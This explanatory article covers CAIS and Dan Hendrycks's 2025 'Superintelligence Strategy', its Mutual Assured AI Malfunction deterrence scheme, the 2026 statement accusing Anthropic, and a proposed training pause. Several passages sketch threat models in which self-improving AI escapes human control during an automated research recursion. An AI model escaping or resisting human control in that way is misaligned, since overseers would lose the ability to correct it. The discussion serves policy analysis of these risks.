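In March 2025 Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) published "Superintelligence Strategy," which proposed a strategy for governments preparing for AI that surpasses people. The paper dismissed a voluntary moratorium on AI development as unworkable. In November 2026 Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause in the largest training runs, and CAIS launched a public statement against Anthropic the same day.

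### Rival states, terrorists and runaway AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They warn that as AI approaches that level, a state could use it to dominate its rivals, terrorists could use it to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and people could lose control of it. Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

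Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for every sale, a record of every resale and inspectors who check that the chips are where they should be. A chip's location could also be checked remotely. A signal travels at most 300 km in a millisecond, so if a computer sends a chip a query and receives the reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km. For most chips, that is precise enough to identify the country they are in.

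"Superintelligence Strategy" also calls for companies to protect their models' weights, verify the identity of customers who need access to hazardous biology capabilities, and let governments test their safeguards. It doesn't expect companies to keep out spies from the strongest states. It argues that trying to do so would mean removing many foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

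Competitiveness covers a state's economic and military strength. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so a Chinese invasion could cut off the West's supply. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend subsidised chip factories at home, easier immigration for AI scientists and a secure supply of drones.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most original part of the strategy is its approach to deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

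"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an "intelligence recursion" as the most important project to deter. In such a project, AI systems do AI research without people, and each generation builds the next. In the paper's example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person, which on speed alone equals a million researchers. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper argues that a state attempting this at full speed would probably lose control.

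The argument for deterrence has five steps:

1. A state that tries to build superintelligence on its own threatens all its rivals. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it could dominate everyone else.
2. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means, because data centres depend on power, cooling, software and staff, all of which an attacker can reach.
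4. The state's leaders can foresee this, so they expect to lose their investment.
5. No state makes the attempt, and each has a reason to accept inspections, which are less costly than sabotage.

Rivals could respond at several levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
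| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, openly hacking a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but they do not want the stand-off to last forever. In their best outcome, trust and prosperity grow until countries can jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion and share the benefits.

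They want the risk of disaster in any such attempt to be extremely low. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times as high.

### Objections to MAIM

Spies might not be able to tell which projects to stop. Suppose there are 100 large AI projects and two are secret bids for superintelligence. If spies correctly flag 90% of such bids and wrongly flag 5% of ordinary projects, they would flag an average of 1.8 real bids and 4.9 ordinary projects. About 27% of the flagged projects would be real bids, so a state that sabotaged them all would mostly hit ordinary ones.

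Hendrycks and colleagues reply that companies are easy to spy on, since a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging service may be enough to get in. They also propose inspections by AI systems that would read a developer's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, without revealing trade secrets. They call this speculative, and the inspected state would have to trust the inspecting AI.

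It is also hard to define when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to sabotage. A nuclear launch is a clear event, but AI research can become automated gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists defining the thresholds among its "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution. It also says a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes that state's project is too dangerous. This may encourage caution, but it means the most suspicious government sets the limit for everyone.

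Keeping sabotage secret can also weaken deterrence. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it hides an attack. But a developer who blames a software bug will fix it and try again. Hidden attacks can delay a project, but they deter only if leaders already believe that rivals are willing and able to carry them out.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence promising but warns that it risks military escalation and would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it. If developers learned to withstand hacking and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain a threat, which would make the stand-off dangerously unstable.

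Hendrycks and colleagues consider such protection unrealistic. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders could still sabotage it. They suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. To contain escalation, they want states to explain in advance how they would respond, improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities.

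They deny advocating attacks on other countries and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence. But they also recommend that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects, and they propose measuring progress on deterrence by the number of critical software flaws that could disable a major project. These are recommendations to prepare for attacks, even if the aim is never to carry them out.

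### The 2025 case against a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected three other strategies: leaving AI unregulated, building superintelligence in a single government project, and agreeing to a voluntary moratorium. They argued that a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret, and a treaty would not hold without verification or the threat of force.

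A table in "Superintelligence Strategy" compares policies with low, medium and high levels of control. "Pause AI" is in the high column. Hendrycks and colleagues say they consistently recommend the medium column, which includes MAIM, mandatory testing and clearer liability. They write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress".

### AI Frontiers

CAIS also promotes policy ideas through AI Frontiers, its online magazine, where outside writers argue about AI and society. Several articles address problems discussed in the 2025 strategy. For example, Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula called for tighter American export controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

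Felix Choussat argued that the United States and China could verify an agreement to slow AI down by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. They would not need the futuristic technology that sceptics consider necessary to stop each country from cheating. His proposal directly addresses the 2025 objection to a moratorium, although both governments would still have to agree to let the auditors in.

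On 9 September 2026 the magazine published Hendrycks's essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce, and many count well-being equally, whatever kind of being has it.

This could be dangerous. Suppose a universe of happy AIs would contain 1,000 times as much well-being as the best human future. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected total well-being would prefer a 1% chance of the AI universe to a guarantee of the best human future, because the expected value of that chance is 10 (0.01 × 1,000), compared with 1 for the human future.

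Few people follow a moral theory that literally. Utilitarians also have a reason to be patient, because a delay of a few years loses little compared with a vast future and may make a good outcome more likely. The danger therefore depends on whether influential people at AI companies both hold the extreme view and act on it.

On the day the essay came out, Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that the post went viral and that public attention to AI risk surged, helped by calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies.

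### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared online. It is about 70 words long and makes four accusations against the company:

- It warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, but is racing to build it first.
- It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and public support.
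- It has "quietly weakened" its safety pledges.
- It has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its attempt to amass power.

CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction was very different. It criticised nobody, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. The website lists about 90 signatories for the new statement, and none gives a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and three winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. Thomas Dietterich, who created ImageNet-C with Hendrycks, also signed, as did David Krueger, who had suggested the 2023 statement.

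The signatories disagree about what should happen instead. Leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up, and Thomas Wolf of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said. The list is therefore evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not of support for a pause.

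Accounts of CAIS's role in the statement differ. Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that CAIS organised it, while the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said that CAIS had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) confirmed in CAIS's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that CAIS had led the effort. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to CAIS.

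*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. By 24 November, more than 1,000 had. The share sale still raised a record $81 billion-plus and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about four times its valuation earlier in the year.

### Is Anthropic racing?

Anthropic develops the kind of technology it warns about. According to Constantin, CAIS also accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The usual defence is that one company cannot stop the others, so it is better for a careful developer to be among the leaders. Anthropic could then study the most advanced models and show that safer methods are practical.

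Nate Soares, a signatory who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this defence in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He was unsure whether it could be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because one might do it more safely than a competitor. But he argued that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complained that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation.

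By then Amodei had joined the public debate about slowing down, and he published an essay on pacing frontier AI development. A company can support a slowdown for everyone and keep competing until there is one without contradicting itself, so neither the essay nor Anthropic's continued research settles whether the company is doing enough to bring a slowdown about.

### The safety brand

Huamani (2026) reported that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". In the same month, PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that experts and former government evaluators thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

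Some of Anthropic's conduct matches its reputation for safety. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic lost its government contract, and on 5 March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred its products from defence work. CAIS covered the dispute in its newsletter and noted that no other AI company had faced an equivalent sanction.

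In a LessWrong discussion of an earlier critique, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a commenter who appears to work at Anthropic said many of the factual claims were wrong. The commenter cited non-public information and said they would have resigned and spoken out years earlier if they agreed with the criticism. Outsiders cannot check that information, and Coxon's resignation shows that insiders disagree.

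### The weakened pledge

The accusation about safety pledges has the clearest support. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. The policy used to commit Anthropic to pausing development if it classified a model as dangerous. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 for cases where a competitor already had a comparable model. In March, CAIS described the change as removing a promise never to release catastrophically harmful AI.

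The word "quietly" is less accurate, because the press covered the change at the time. The AI Now Institute quoted Heidy Khlaaf, one of its researchers, calling it "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Khlaaf also thought Anthropic had always focused its policies too much on future catastrophes and too little on the errors and misuse of existing chatbots.

Anthropic blamed competition and the lack of federal regulation. It argued that if it alone kept stricter commitments, it would fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had similarly written in 2025 that voluntary pauses by industry could not change the race between governments.

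CAIS replied that loosening commitments speeds up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen them further. The exception for comparable models could have the same effect. If every company adopted it, each would wait only until one competitor went ahead, so the least cautious developer would set the standard for the rest.

In the same newsletter, CAIS acknowledged that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also lacked robust commitments not to release models they considered highly dangerous. Anthropic's defenders can fairly ask why the statement names only one company. The reason given in its introduction is that Anthropic alone uses a reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political goals. That is a reason to hold Anthropic to its word, but not evidence that its models are more dangerous than its competitors'.

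### Self-serving lobbying

The accusation about lobbying is harder to assess because critics disagree about what Anthropic did wrong. The statement says Anthropic lobbied for self-serving rules, while CAIS's announcement accuses it of weakening safety bills. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, who criticised AI safety advocates in 2025, says Amodei uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. A company could support some strict rules and weaken others, but the same bill can't be both too weak to protect the public and too strict for smaller competitors to follow.

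In California, Anthropic pressed for changes that weakened SB 1047, but a year later it supported SB 53. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so it was probably not designed to protect Anthropic from small competitors.

Critics gained newer evidence when Anthropic's draft of a federal law leaked in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then explained that Anthropic had turned its published policy proposals into a bill at policymakers' request and shared it with a few congressional offices. He said the draft left out some measures Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language.

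Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he accepted that a draft bill need not contain everything its author wants, but argued that legislators would use this one as a starting point for negotiation and that its terms were poor. The leak shows that Anthropic was willing to propose less than it said it wanted. The draft alone doesn't show whether this was out of self-interest or a judgement about what Congress would pass.

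### The call for a pause

Hendrycks made his own proposal at the DealBook Summit on 18 November, hours after giving up his advisory posts. As Constantin reported, he called for an indefinite pause in the biggest training runs. Developers could still train narrow models, such as voice models and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They could also keep selling access to their existing models. In the meantime, they could make those models more reliable and secure, and help fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

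The exemptions would let companies keep their current products and income, which addresses some of the economic objections. Hendrycks also played down the loss to medicine. He said leading developers other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and some have one or none, because they earn their money from coding. But general models can help medical researchers even if their developers have no healthcare team, so a pause could still delay some treatments.

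Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. "So now it's, we're going to need a more blunt intervention," he said. He thought that the midterm elections had shown how strongly American voters felt about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly.

Companies did fight SB 1047, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws on frontier models. His complaint is more accurate about Congress. It also explains only why he changed tactics in the United States. In 2025 his main objections to a moratorium were that armed forces would want the banned capabilities and that rival countries could cheat. An American law could make a pause compulsory for American companies, but it could not bind China. MAIM's threat of sabotage might persuade other states to pause too, but the combined policy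 would then have all the detection and escalation problems described above.

### Would a pause require a surveillance state?

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, was on the same panel. He said that enforcing a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

The amount of surveillance needed depends on the size of the training runs. Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ operations, as in SB 1047, and each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Few organisations own that many chips, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Inspectors could check those sites without watching ordinary people's computers.

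The task would get harder over time. If better methods let developers build an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computing power, they would need only about 320 chips, not many more than the 256 older ones CAIS advertised for its academic cluster. Inspectors would then have to monitor universities and thousands of ordinary companies, or accept that some developers could evade the pause. Hodak's objection is weak against a short pause on the largest runs, but much stronger against the indefinite pause Hendrycks proposed.
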